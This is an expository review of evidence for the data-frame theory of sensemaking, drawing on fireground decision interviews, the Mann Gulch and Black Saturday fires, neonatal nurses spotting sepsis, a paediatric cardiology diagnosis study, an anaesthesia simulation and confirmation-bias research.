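One lieutenant had to secure a semi-conscious woman lying face down across the metal supports of a highway sign. The standard harness fastens from the front, and when he imagined turning her over, he realized it would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason and could not think of a simple way to adapt it. He settled on a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders. He decided in less than a minute and never compared one device with another.

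The belt was much too big. The woman slid through it and fell, but firefighters on a ladder below caught her. The lieutenant had evidently not imagined how a belt made to go over heavy coats would fit a slender woman. Imagining an action can reveal only the problems that a person knows enough to foresee.

### When expectations fail

In this model, people understand a situation mostly by recognising it. Sensemaking becomes necessary when the fire does not behave as expected, and the 1988 description of the model has no step for that. Only three of the 156 decisions depended on such a mismatch. The researchers later regretted that their time estimates covered only the choice of an action and left out the time spent understanding the situation, "which in many cases is the most important aspect of the decision".

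The best-known of the three mismatches, which Klein retold in his 1998 book *Sources of Power*, happened about ten years before the interview. A captain led his crew into a house and found flames in a room towards the back. His frame was an ordinary fire in that room, so he expected water to cool it. The crew sprayed the flames, but the room stayed unusually hot and was strangely quiet. The captain did not know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards part of the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. The captain credited a "sixth sense", while Klein and colleagues inferred that he had reacted to a pattern of heat, sound and water that did not fit his frame.

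The quiet illustrates how a frame helps to create data. It meant something to the captain because he expected a fire that hot to be loud. He questioned his frame without finding another, much like the airline captain who switched off the automation and flew by hand.

The incident account at the back of the report is less straightforward than the version in the main text, and says that the captain was still inside when the floor of the next room gave way. He had gone to a window to ask about a man he believed was missing and to call for another hose, and he escaped by jumping out. The call for another hose suggests that he had not entirely given up on fighting the fire from there, so his doubt may have been weaker at the time than the story of a narrow escape makes it seem.

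A fire in a four-storey apartment building involved a longer series of changes. A caller reported a fire in the basement, and the captain in charge suspected burning rubbish.

| What the captain learned | How he understood the fire | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| No smoke or flames at the front | Probably a small rubbish fire | Went down to the basement to look |
| Flames filled the laundry chute | A fire climbing the chute, which he could stop from above | Ordered a hose inside, meaning it to go to the second floor |
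| Crews found that the fire had passed the first, second and then third floors | The same fire, further ahead than he had thought | Sent new hoses to the second and then the third floor |
| Flames were rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing at the front | A fire spreading across the top floor, beyond his crew's control | Called for more crews and began to evacuate the building |

The reports from the first three floors fit the captain's frame. Fire in a chute is expected to climb, so he could still believe that the next hose would get ahead of it. The flames at the front did not fit, because they were a long way from the chute. He worked out that the fire must have reached the top, hit the ceiling and spread along the hall. This is reframing in the full sense, since his goal changed from putting out the fire to saving the residents. The front stairs had hardly mattered to him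 before, but they were now the escape route he most needed to protect, and about twenty people got out.

This account is also inconsistent, since the main text says he saw smoke coming from the eaves, not flames on the landing. The interviewers built a timeline, so the order of events is probably reliable, but exactly which cue changed his mind is less certain. That is a serious limitation for a theory about how particular cues change a frame.

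At the pumping station, the fire chiefs started without a suitable frame. An oil tank had ruptured and caught fire in bitter cold, with no water at the site and very little foam. The chiefs, who came from six small towns, spent two days trying to work out what to do and a third day just planning. One said "our heads were like stone". They finally brought in consultants who had fought fires of this size and immediately saw what was needed. The chiefs were experienced firefighters but still reasoned like novices, which supports the theory's claim that expertise lies largely in specific knowledge.

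Experience can also work against a commander. Klein and colleagues note that fire commanders tend to fight a fire for too long because they are wholly oriented towards putting it out. A later interview study, *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, discusses the similar idea of "dysfunctional momentum", in which people continue with a failing course of action despite warning cues. This differs a little from fixation as the data-frame theory describes it, because a commander may understand that the effort is failing and still be reluctant to give up the building.

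### Mann Gulch

*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993), which came from outside Klein's group, is the most influential account of firefighters who kept the wrong expectation. It analysed a wildfire that killed 13 men in Mann Gulch, Montana, on 5 August 1949. Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote country, had landed there and joined a ranger already on the ground. The spotters on their aircraft expected a "10:00 fire", one the crew could surround by ten o'clock the next morning.

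According to Weick, the men kept this expectation even as the fire increasingly contradicted it. The flames across the gulch looked intense, but one of the crew was taking photographs. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, had worried that the forest near where they landed could be a death trap, yet he and the ranger stopped to eat. The others could easily conclude that the danger was not serious.

At about 5:40 p.m., Dodge was leading the crew towards the river when he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. He turned the men around and led them up a steep, grassy slope, with flames 30 feet high gaining on them. He told them to drop their tools. Then he lit a second fire just ahead and shouted to the men to lie down on the burnt ground, where the main fire would have no fuel. Nobody joined him. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others escaped through a crevice in the ridge.

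Weick wrote before the data-frame theory existed, so the match between his account and the theory is only retrospective. The 10:00 fire works well as a frame, and the photographs and the meal worked like knowledge shields. Other people's behaviour is a new source of reassurance in this case. Joe, the student pilot, had to think of his own excuse for the oversized town, whereas the smokejumpers only had to look at their calm colleagues.

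The case also challenges the assumption by Klein's group that people who give up one frame can look for another. In Weick's account, the men lost that ability. They were strung out along the slope, could hardly hear one another, and had just heard an order to throw away their tools, which were part of their identity as firefighters. As the crew stopped working as a group, each man became more frightened and less able to make sense of what Dodge was doing.

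A simpler explanation is that most of the men lacked knowledge and data. Escape fires became part of firefighters' training only after Mann Gulch, so an order to lie down in one would have sounded mad even to a calm and united crew. Dodge was also the only one who saw the fire cross the gulch. Running for the ridge was a reasonable response to what the others knew, and it saved two of them. But lack of knowledge cannot explain everything, since Dodge seems to have improvised the escape fire himself.

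The evidence does not show which of these explanations is right. Weick took his facts from *Young Men and Fire*, a 1992 book by Norman Maclean, who started collecting documents in 1976, more than twenty years after Dodge died. Maclean took the other two survivors back to the gulch and found that they remembered events before they reached safety less accurately than those afterwards. Weick inferred what the dead men thought about the meal and the order to drop their tools. *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog post about Weick's work, asks whether his empirical analysis is right, since so much theory and practical advice depends on it. The question is fair, because the story is so persuasive that readers can easily forget how little anyone knows about what the men thought.

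### Two crews in a firestorm

Studies of failed sensemaking rarely include people in similar danger who survived. Dwyer (2021), in *Enacting safety*, examined what happened to two volunteer crews in Victoria, Australia, on 7 February 2009 (Black Saturday), when bushfires killed 173 people. The crews drove to Coombs Road in Kinglake West expecting a small local fire. *Surviving a firestorm*, an earlier conference paper on the same case, reconstructs the events from a debriefing report.

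Small fires were starting along the road, some behind the trucks. The first crew saw how the fire was behaving ahead and turned back. The leader of the second crew judged that driving out would be more dangerous than staying at a house, and warned the first crew to retreat. The first crew got through the flames. Its leader guided the driver, who could see little more than the gravel just in front of the truck.

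The main fire then reached the house, with flames one firefighter estimated at 80 metres or more. The second crew could not get through on the congested radio. They fought the fire with a pump floating in the swimming pool until a tree damaged their hoses and the pump ran out of fuel. One of them recalled that they were "mesmerised by the flames" and lost track of the wider situation. They sheltered inside with the residents until the worst of the fire had passed, then mended the hose with duct tape and went back to putting out small fires. Three of them were injured, but everyone in the house survived.

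The two papers use "cues" and "frames" in Weick's sense, so they do not apply the data-frame theory, but the case fits it well. The crews began with the frame of a local fire and replaced it when they realised that the main fire was approaching. Their goal changed from fighting the fire to surviving it, then back to fighting it. Some of the frames listed in *Surviving a firestorm* fit the theory less well. Its "maintenance frame", for instance, amounts to recognising that the equipment can be repaired, which explains nothing about the fire.

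The case also shows that people can keep revising their understanding under extreme threat. *Surviving a firestorm* suggests that familiar routines and a continuing sense of being firefighters helped the crews control their fear. The paper contrasts this with Mann Gulch, but Weick had likewise argued that the smokejumpers there were worse off once they no longer felt like a fire crew.

The comparison between the two disasters is weak because the Australians had a truck, a water supply and a house to shelter in, while the smokejumpers were on an open slope with a fire minutes behind them. Dwyer chose a case in which everyone lived, so it cannot show how often crews with the same routines die. He relied on documents to spare the firefighters from reliving the day, so he could not ask them what they had believed at each point.

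### Newer studies of fire crews

Research since 2020 has partly addressed the problem of memory. In *Analyzing the Collective Activity of Firefighters During Urban Fire Simulation*, Bossard, Prost and colleagues (2022) explicitly used the data-frame theory, in the version Klein's group later adapted for teams. They followed 11 French firefighters through three full-scale training exercises of 10 to 18 minutes. Each trainee wore a helmet camera and explained their actions immediately afterwards while watching the recording. The researchers could therefore compare what trainees said they had noticed with what had been in front of them.

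The researchers found that the team had two levels of understanding, one of the whole incident and one of each firefighter's immediate surroundings, and that the leader coordinated the two. A frame that is adequate for the person holding the hose may therefore be inadequate for the commander outside. The study describes sensemaking in more detail than the older interviews could, but it does not test the theory, because the researchers used the theory's categories to interpret the recordings.

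Other recent studies approach the same problem with different concepts. Sallis, Catherwood and colleagues (2022), in *Situation Awareness and Habitual or Resting Bias*, studied fire service personnel making command decisions in training incidents. Some tended to accept only limited information despite their expertise, while others accepted a broader range. If such habits are stable, two commanders with the same knowledge could build different frames from the same fire, and the knowledge Klein emphasizes would not fully explain their frames. Frykmer, McNamee and Eriksson (2024) used interviews and incident reports from one large fire to study how a fire service defines and solves complex problems. Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020), in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, returned to Weick's argument after a 2013 wildfire killed 19 firefighters in Arizona. They focused on enactment,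 Weick's term for how people's own actions shape the situation they then have to understand.

The older firefighting evidence is more useful as an illustration of the data-frame theory than as a test of it. The 1985 interviews were about choosing actions, and Klein's team later used them to revise the theory. The disaster studies were also unlikely to contradict the theory, because a researcher who knows how a fire ended can usually find a frame that explains what people did.

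A training exercise could provide a stricter test. Researchers could hide the main fire in a basement, as in the captain's house, and ask commanders beforehand how they expect the visible flames to respond to water. Helmet cameras would record when each cue appeared and when each commander changed the plan. If the theory is right, commanders with more precise expectations should notice sooner that the flames aren't responding as expected. If they don't, that would be evidence against one of the theory's main claims about expertise.

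## Evidence from medicine

A laboratory test or an operation often shows whether someone understood a patient correctly, while researchers who study fires rarely get such a clear answer. In one case from the 2007 chapter, which Commoncog reproduces, a nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit realised a premature baby was in trouble before the laboratory confirmed an infection.

### An afternoon in intensive care

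The nurse was the baby's main carer and knew her well. The baby was usually alert, took her feeds and no longer needed a drip. She often stopped breathing for a moment and her heart then slowed, but the nurses could easily rouse her. Her laboratory results that morning were very good. The nurse's frame was that the baby was making excellent progress.

At 2:30 the mother came to hold her baby, who only half looked at her. When someone lifted the baby's arm, it dropped straight back onto the bed. The baby's monitor readings and blood pressure were normal, and she was tolerating her feeds. The limpness counted as data for the nurse because she knew how the baby usually responded to her mother, while a nurse who had never met the baby might have thought she was sleepy.

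At about 3:50 the baby's skin began to lose its pink colour, and blue rings appeared around her eyes. About ten minutes later, while restarting a feed, the nurse found a lot of food still in the baby's stomach. She thought the food might not have settled because the mother had been holding the baby. This was a reasonable way to preserve the frame, but it didn't explain the changes in the baby's colour.

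By 5:00 the baby was grey, and her breathing pauses and slow heartbeats were becoming more frequent. The nurse had accepted such episodes as normal for this baby. Now she interpreted them differently, because she also considered that the baby's heart did not normally slow while her mother was holding her. The baby was slightly cool, her abdomen had grown by 2 cm since the morning, and her stomach, which was usually empty between feeds, held 5 to 9 cc.

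The nurses tried one more harmless explanation, that she needed to pass stool, and gave her suppositories. Her abdomen shrank, but she stayed grey and the pauses continued to increase. The treatment also tested the explanation, because it removed only the sign that constipation explained best. A blood gas test gave poor results, so the nurses put her back on oxygen. The doctor ordered new laboratory tests, which showed the infection.

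Commoncog describes the nurse as working with two frames, "this premie is doing fine" and "this premie has sepsis", a life-threatening reaction to infection. In that reading, she began to build the second frame as soon as the baby violated her expectations. In her own account, she does not mention infection until the results arrive, and says only that they already knew the baby was "in trouble". For much of the afternoon, her second frame may have been no more specific than that, which hardly counts as an explanation.

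### What experienced nurses look for

Beth Crandall and her colleagues at Klein Associates began collecting such cases in the late 1980s. In 1993 Crandall and Getchell-Reiter reported on 17 nurses with an average of about eight years in neonatal intensive care. When the nurses first described incidents in their own words, they left out many of the cues they had used or mentioned them only vaguely, but the critical decision method brought out far more. The nurses had used 70 cues for the five most common diagnoses, and the researchers could not find 25 of these cues in the medical or nursing literature of the time.

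In one of the incidents, an experienced nurse and a junior nurse saw the same signs in the same baby. The junior nurse had noticed the baby's temperature falling and turned up the incubator. She took the baby's lethargy for sleepiness. The experienced nurse connected these signs with a slightly swollen abdomen, blotchy skin and a heel prick that was still bleeding, and alerted a doctor. The baby had sepsis. The junior nurse had responded sensibly to each sign, but warming the baby had made the fall in temperature harder to see.

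More than a third of the cues were missing from the literature, which is good evidence that the nurses knew things they could not have learned from books. To show that all 25 cues are reliable signs of illness, researchers would also have to count how often they appear in babies who stay well. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes a plan for experienced and novice nurses to judge whether the resulting profile of nurses' decisions is valid, but nurses can recognise their own reasoning in it even if some of the cues are poor predictors of illness.

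Laura Militello, also of Klein Associates, applied the method to necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a baby's bowel becomes infected and dies. It kills 20% to 40% of the babies who develop it, and its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. For *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), she interviewed 14 highly experienced and five less experienced nurses at three hospitals. She asked them for cases in which they had correctly suspected the disease, as well as false alarms and cases they had missed.

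Including both correct suspicions and false alarms was better than asking only for successes. But the published results group the cues by how worried the nurse was, without separating correct suspicions from false alarms, so they do not show which cues distinguish the two. The roughly 31 incidents contained 117 changes in a nurse's assessment. Two raters agreed well on which cues the nurses had used (a kappa of .81) and less well on what the nurses had done (.50).

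Nurses could explain away nearly every cue when it occurred alone, and an experienced nurse's first step was to search the baby's chart for a harmless explanation. The nurses changed their minds when cues combined:

- One or two early digestive signs, such as a growing abdomen or food left in the stomach, made them mildly suspicious and led them to look for more.
- Two or more of these together with signs of infection, such as poor colour or more frequent breathing pauses, usually led them to call a doctor or the nurse in charge.
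- A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, led them to call a doctor immediately.

The limp baby had reached the second of these stages by 5:00, so her signs suggested the bowel disease as well as a general infection. The nurse had good reason to call for help before knowing which the baby had.

Commoncog argues that the nurse could not have relied on a checklist, because the symptoms of sepsis differ from one premature baby to another. Yet Militello's scheme is close to a checklist, and Klein Associates turned its findings on sepsis into a written guide for nurses. A checklist can remind a nurse to look for a change in activity, but she has to know how active the baby normally is to recognize one.

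Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses. The less experienced nurses all had at least two years in nursing, which may be long enough to learn the pattern. But the study included only five of them, so it could easily have missed a difference.

### Four children with heart disease

The nurses' cases show people changing frames successfully, but they come from memory. Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues, in *LCS*, a study from the early 1980s, watched people diagnose the same patients under controlled conditions. It took place at the University of Minnesota, and its 12 participants differed greatly in experience:

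- four medical students who had just finished six weeks of paediatric cardiology and had each managed 25 to 30 children with heart disease
- four trainees who had managed about 150 such patients
- four "experts", of whom two were senior cardiologists with more than 20 years of practice and 5,000 to 10,000 patients, and two were fellows, doctors still training in the specialty, with about 400

Each participant read four real patient files aloud, one finding at a time, and said what they were thinking. The files went from history and physical examination to X-ray and electrocardiogram. Some files were garden-path problems, in which early cues suggested a common disease and other findings contradicted it. Jenny Rudolph later used the same kind of problem in an anaesthesia simulator. The last four columns show how many participants in each group gave the correct diagnosis.

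| True disease | Tempting alternative | Students (4) | Trainees (4) | Fellows (2) | Senior cardiologists (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing just below the aortic valve | Narrowing at the valve itself | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All the veins from the lungs entering the wrong side of the heart | A hole between the upper chambers | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| An open passage between the aorta and the lung artery | None | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
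| A closed pulmonary valve | A closed tricuspid valve | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first case, a murmur and a vibration in the chest suggested the common form of the disease, in which the valve itself is narrow. Such a valve usually clicks as it opens, but this patient's heart did not click. Eight of the 12 participants still chose the common form. Six of them never mentioned the correct disease, although all six knew it well enough to describe it when the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

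Four of the eight had recognised that the missing click counted against their diagnosis. One student later suggested that whoever examined the patient might have failed to hear it, a typical knowledge shield. He and one trainee also seemed to believe that an enlarged aorta causes the click, so they were reassured when the X-ray showed one. In fact, the narrow valve causes both the click and the enlargement, so an enlarged aorta cannot substitute for the click. Their textbook, written by James Moller, one of the researchers, stated or strongly implied the mistaken version.

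The fourth case depended on a textbook rule. The patient was four days old, and the heart's electrical axis, a direction measured by the electrocardiogram, was +50 degrees. By the rule, this was far enough to the left to indicate a closed tricuspid valve, and three of the four trainees chose that diagnosis. The experts wanted an axis near zero or below before accepting that diagnosis. Three of them gave the right answer, but one senior cardiologist chose a third disease. The students' results are slightly uncertain because, according to the study's text, all their answers fell outside the group of likely diseases, but its list of diagnoses shows one student with the correct answer.

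Phillips and Battaglia simplify these results when they say that less experienced doctors followed the textbook and got the diagnosis wrong, while more experienced doctors took the patient's history into account and got it right. Only the fourth case fits their claim about the textbook, and the experts did better there because they had a more exact idea of what an electrocardiogram should look like. Accuracy also did not rise steadily with experience. The two fellows had seen more than twice as many patients as the trainees, yet both got the first two cases wrong.

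### Sets of competing diagnoses

The researchers had expected experts to group easily confused diseases into what they called logical competitor sets. For the first case, the set contained three forms of aortic narrowing, which occur at the valve, below it and above it. Someone who thinks of the whole set can use the murmur as evidence for all three, then look for findings that separate them. Commoncog suggests that this helps doctors overcome the difficulty of using one anchor for more than one frame.

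The two senior cardiologists used these sets differently. One usually considered several diseases in a set as soon as a strong cue appeared and tested them together, which the researchers call precaution. The other focused on the most likely disease and considered the alternatives only when a finding contradicted it, which they call extraction. In the first case, the second cardiologist was sure of the common form until the expected click was missing, and then immediately considered the other two.

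The evidence for extraction is weaker. In the third case, where nothing contradicted the obvious diagnosis, the same cardiologist mentioned no alternatives and looked like a beginner. The researchers believe he had the set of alternatives available, and in the fourth case he named a category of diseases before choosing one. But an expert who silently holds alternatives and a novice who has none behave the same way until a finding contradicts the obvious diagnosis.

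The second case shows how a textbook category can keep someone from thinking of the right disease. The patient was slightly blue because blood from the lungs was mixing with blood that had not yet picked up oxygen. Textbooks put the patient's disease among those that turn patients blue, and the three competing diagnoses among those that do not. All four increase blood flow through the right side of the heart, and the senior cardiologists had evidently grouped them by that feature. Several other participants thought of the partial form of the disease, in which only some of the veins are misplaced, but never of the total form. One of the 12 participants phoned the next day to say he had thought of the correct diagnosis.

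Diseases in a competitor set could appear together in a textbook, contrary to Commoncog's claim that they never would. The three forms of aortic narrowing are an obvious example, and the researchers used a reference book's lists of similar diseases to check and extend their sets.

Considering the whole set of candidate diseases also did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. One fellow compared all three forms of aortic narrowing on five findings, more than either senior cardiologist did, and still chose the wrong form. A trainee considered all four diseases in the second case but rejected the correct one because she believed a five-year-old was too old to have it.

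The senior cardiologist who favoured precaution considered at least ten varieties of the disease in that second case. That is well over the data-frame theory's limit of three frames, unless all ten varieties count as versions of one frame.

Twelve participants are too few to establish how experts in general behave, and the claims about precaution and extraction are based on two people. Moller also chose most of the diseases in the sets, and the senior cardiologists taught in the same university's paediatric cardiology division. Some of the agreement between their groupings and his may reflect how cardiologists in that division thought about heart disease.

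### Why the strategy suits medicine

A competitor set takes years to learn, so it is most useful where the possibilities stay the same. According to Commoncog, this is why the strategy works in medicine but not in fields such as business. The human body changes so little that a doctor can use the same set for most of a career. In a field that changes quickly, experts instead settle on a frame early and watch for signs that it is wrong.

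The same argument applies to war. Diseases produce misleading symptoms, but a commander who knows which explanations the enemy will consider can deliberately arrange the evidence to favour the wrong one. Unlike the senior cardiologists, officers also rarely see thousands of comparable cases with a confirmed answer.

The difference between medicine and military work is one of degree. Congenital heart disease suits competitor sets unusually well because the heart has only so many parts that can be missing, closed or connected wrongly. Doctors who saw AIDS in 1981 or Covid-19 in early 2020 did not have the disease in their sets. Some military knowledge, such as how a tank company positions itself in the desert, is fairly stable. The Afghan governor was harder to explain with a competitor set because officers had to think of an explanation specific to one man and his province.

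### The theory in clinical research

In *Expert Medical Decision-Making*, Hudson and Singh explicitly apply the data-frame theory to physicians. They argue that traditional decision theory does not reflect the time pressure physicians often work under. A physician first has to make sense of the patient, and Hudson and Singh consider the data-frame theory the best model of this process. They expect the theory to change how people think about clinical information systems, communication and medical education. Their argument is conceptual, so it shows that the theory can describe medical work but does not test whether it does so better than rival theories.

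Clinical researchers seem to have taken up the group's interview method more readily than its theory. According to Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer (2019), in *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, methods of this type have uncovered information that experts had previously held only as intuition. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review of nursing studies, concludes that nurses follow patterns of subtle cues over time, rather than single cues, and keep comparing a patient's present state with the previous one. The limp baby's nurse did the same. But the reviewed studies all used the same kind of interview, which depends on memory.

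Much of the newer work concerns sepsis. In *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training*, Patterson, Militello and colleagues, including Klein (2016), used interviews to study how novices and experts notice and interpret clinical cues, because resident physicians were working shorter hours and seeing fewer critically ill patients. Militello (2026) uses the development of sepsis training as a case study in an overview of her work. In *Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method* (2026), researchers built simulation scenarios for nursing students from similar interviews, then asked sepsis specialists to agree on what a course should contain. Interviews and expert agreement are sensible ways to design a course, but to find out whether it works, researchers would have to measure whether its graduates recognise sepsis earlier.

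*Understanding the processes involved in sepsis recognition across clinical contexts*, another study from 2026, uses different categories but describes a similar problem. One nurse struggled to explain what she saw beyond saying that such patients "look different". Another said that drugs or a blow to the head could cause the same signs. When the information was unclear, nurses used what they had to decide what to try, much as the neonatal nurses did with the suppositories. Patients who arrive from outside the hospital are harder to assess because the nurse may not know how they normally look.

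Knowledge of what is normal for one patient can also get lost when a shift ends. Militello recommended that electronic charts graph changes over time and highlight values outside the expected range. These features would have made the limp baby's growing abdomen easier to spot at 5:00, but they would not have helped at 2:30, when the only warning was how she lay in her mother's arms, which no monitor recorded.

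### Diagnosis as hypothesis testing

When Klein's group developed its theory, most medical researchers already held that doctors diagnose by forming hypotheses from a few cues and testing them against further findings. Groups led by Arthur Elstein and Howard Barrows studied this process in the 1970s. Feltovich and colleagues report that both groups found experienced and inexperienced diagnosticians using it in much the same way, and considering similar numbers of hypotheses at once. They differed in which hypotheses they thought of and how accurately they interpreted the findings. The same physician could also do well on one type of case and badly on another.

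By 1978, medical researchers had concluded that experts and novices reason alike but know different things. About 25 years later, Phillips and Battaglia were surprised to find the same among Army officers. The medical research makes their conclusion more credible, because it came from another field and used other methods, but also less original.

The two accounts also describe knowledge in similar ways. Feltovich and colleagues, who drew partly on Minsky's idea of frames, held that a diagnostician has a model of each disease that specifies its physiology and the findings a patient should show. Such a model does most of what a frame does. In the first heart case, one student and one trainee thought of aortic narrowing only after reading that there was no click, and they never returned to that finding. Someone whose model included the click would have had a reason to go back and look for it.

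The data-frame theory adds most by explaining where findings come from. The heart study gave all participants typed findings in a fixed order, and the researchers acknowledge that this removed much of the work of collecting data and reading X-rays. Somebody else had already listened to the patient's heart and decided that the missing click was worth recording. In intensive care, the nurse had to notice for herself that the baby was limp, and she noticed because she expected the baby to respond to her mother. That expectation came from the frame "this baby is doing well", which no doctor would list as a diagnosis.

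The theory is particularly useful for explaining how staff notice that a patient is getting worse. When a patient arrives with chest pain, staff already know there is something to diagnose, and hypothesis testing describes the next steps well. But a nurse looking after a baby who seemed healthy that morning first has to notice that something is wrong.

Hypothesis testing has a clearer standard for judging evidence than the data-frame theory, which has no comparable rule for deciding which data should outweigh others. In hypothesis testing, a finding is useful if it is likely under one disease and unlikely under its competitors, so the missing click should have counted for more than the murmur, which all three forms of aortic narrowing could produce. But this rule helps only if the doctor is already considering the right disease, or if it makes the doctor doubtful enough to look further. In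 11 of the 16 wrong diagnoses in the first two heart cases, the participant had never mentioned the right disease.

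## Does it help or harm to commit early to a hypothesis?

Many of the doctors in the heart study settled on a common disease and never thought of the right one. Psychologists who study cognitive biases, or systematic errors in judgment, have a standard remedy: put off the conclusion and look for evidence against it. Klein's group disagrees, arguing that people need a frame early because it supplies expectations, and only someone with definite expectations can notice when events violate them. *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* lists commitment to hypotheses and confirmation bias among five subjects on which the data-frame theory conflicts with common beliefs.

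Committing to a hypothesis can mean acting on it or believing it. A doctor can treat a patient for asthma to see whether the treatment works, while thinking asthma is only slightly more likely than the alternatives. Much of the evidence is about one kind of commitment, but writers on both sides tend to apply it to the other.

### Thirty-nine doctors and a blocked breathing tube

Klein's group relies heavily on an experiment by Jenny Rudolph. For her doctoral dissertation, *Into the big muddy and out again* (2003), Rudolph worked with teachers at Harvard Medical School on a technique meant to reduce fixation among trainee anaesthetists. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes the emergency she used and the results.

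In a simulation, each of 39 advanced trainees took over the anaesthetic for a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. The patient was a computer-controlled mannequin in a fully equipped and staffed operating room. Her oxygen level soon began to fall because the trainee could not get enough air into her lungs. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little of the paralysing drug could all explain this, but some evidence contradicted each explanation. The real cause was mucus that had partly blocked the breathing tube, and treating the other possible causes brought no lasting improvement.

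Rudolph recorded the diagnoses, tests and treatments that the doctors mentioned as they worked, and later watched the video with them. She found four patterns of reasoning.

| Pattern | Doctors | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Treatment steps per diagnosis | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled: hardly any diagnosis or action | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
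| Fixated: kept to one wrong diagnosis | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabonding: jumped between diagnoses without testing them properly | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive: worked through the steps for one or more diagnoses | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

The middle three columns are averages. Morrison and colleagues write in their introduction that nine doctors diagnosed the problem correctly, but their table shows only seven who resolved it.

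In 2006 Klein, Moon and Hoffman summarised the experiment as showing that the doctors who speculated early and then tested their speculation did best. The results support the claim about testing. Adaptive doctors took about twice as many steps per diagnosis as the others, and nobody outside that group solved the problem. But the table doesn't measure how early anyone speculated. The fixated doctors, who all failed, also formed a diagnosis quickly. The adaptive doctors considered five diagnoses on average, so most of them did not pick one and stay with it.

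The experiment is also a poor test of the advice to delay judgment. Vagabonding doctors formed one view after another and dropped each before testing it, rather than waiting for evidence before forming a view. The stalled doctors came closest to having no hypothesis, but there were only two of them. The experiment does show that considering more possibilities is not enough by itself, since vagabonding was more common than fixation and equally unsuccessful.

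Even the result on testing calls for some caution. Rudolph worked out the four patterns from the recordings in the last part of her project, after revising her theory and some of her measures. She defined the adaptive pattern partly by the number of treatment steps, so adaptive doctors would be expected to take more of them. Success may also have led to some of the extra steps, because a doctor who suspects a blocked tube has good reason to complete the procedure for clearing it.

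Rudolph attributed the failures to weak reflection and communication, and to doctors' limited ability to monitor their own thinking, rather than to gaps in their technical knowledge. This fits badly with the rest of the data-frame theory, because Klein's group holds that knowledge is mainly what separates good sensemaking from bad. Rudolph's interpretation is supported by the fact that a blocked tube is a fairly common problem that all these doctors had met in their training. However, a doctor can know about blocked tubes and still fail to recognise one that lets some air through.

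### How a little bias could help

Morrison and colleagues built a computer model to explain the patterns. Its imaginary doctor reasons as follows.

1. She starts with a leading diagnosis, which she gives a plausibility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. She works through the treatment steps. Each step produces evidence, which supports the diagnosis if it is correct and counts against it if it is wrong.
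3. The more plausible she finds her diagnosis, the less weight she gives to new evidence, so belief tends to strengthen itself.
4. An alternative diagnosis gains plausibility while the patient fails to improve. If it overtakes the leading one, she switches to it and starts its treatment from the beginning.

In the main simulations, the fourth diagnosis she considers is correct and the rest are wrong. Changing only the strength of the self-confirming effect in step 3 produces three of the four patterns. When the effect is strong, she never leaves her first diagnosis. When it is weak, she reaches the correct diagnosis but drops it before the supporting evidence has built up, and moves on to wrong ones. When it is moderate, she rejects three wrong diagnoses and keeps the fourth.

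How quickly the doctor acts also matters. The researchers took the doctor with the weak effect and varied the time she needed for the treatment steps from 1 to 16 minutes. The faster versions settled on the correct diagnosis because the evidence arrived before a rival diagnosis could become as plausible, while the slower ones kept switching between diagnoses. A doctor who acts slowly therefore needs more confidence in her diagnosis to succeed than one who acts quickly.

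Morrison and colleagues conclude that good diagnosis needs some of the same self-confirming interpretation that causes fixation. The version published a year later, *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009), explicitly mentions confirmation bias in making this point.

This result depends on the fourth step, in which the alternative diagnosis becomes more plausible just because time passes without improvement, even if no evidence favours it over the leading one. This makes the simulated doctor impatient, and bias helps her by offsetting that impatience. A rule such as "finish the tests for one diagnosis before starting on another" would protect her equally well without requiring her to misjudge any evidence. The model therefore gives no strong reason for her to commit to believing a diagnosis, as long as she commits to finishing the tests for it.

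The researchers acknowledge that fixation could also come from being slow to think of alternatives, and that there is too little data to choose among the many possible models.

### The case for holding back

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, gives the best-known account of what can go wrong with an early hypothesis. He defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour one's existing beliefs, expectations or current hypothesis. People usually do this unwittingly, unlike a lawyer who deliberately argues one side for a client, and they do it even when they have no personal interest in the answer.

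His account has a clear standard for good reasoning, the likelihood ratio:

p(D | H) / p(D | not H)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation D if the hypothesis H is true, divided by the probability of D if H is false. An observation is useful evidence only if this ratio is well above or below 1. Falling oxygen, for example, is likely with asthma, but it is about as likely with a collapsed lung or a blocked tube, so it does almost nothing to show which of the three the patient has. Someone who thinks only about asthma considers only the first probability and may count the falling oxygen as support. Nickerson reports that people often reason in this way.

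A classic demonstration is a task the British psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and tested this with sets such as 8-10-12. If the real rule is "increasing numbers", every such set fits, and the person becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

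N. E. Wetherick objected in 1962 that the choice of a test does not reveal its purpose. Someone who proposes 3-5-7 may want to confirm "numbers increasing by two" or to eliminate "successive even numbers". Wason replied with further analyses and experiments, which suggested that some participants understood how to eliminate a hypothesis but many did not.

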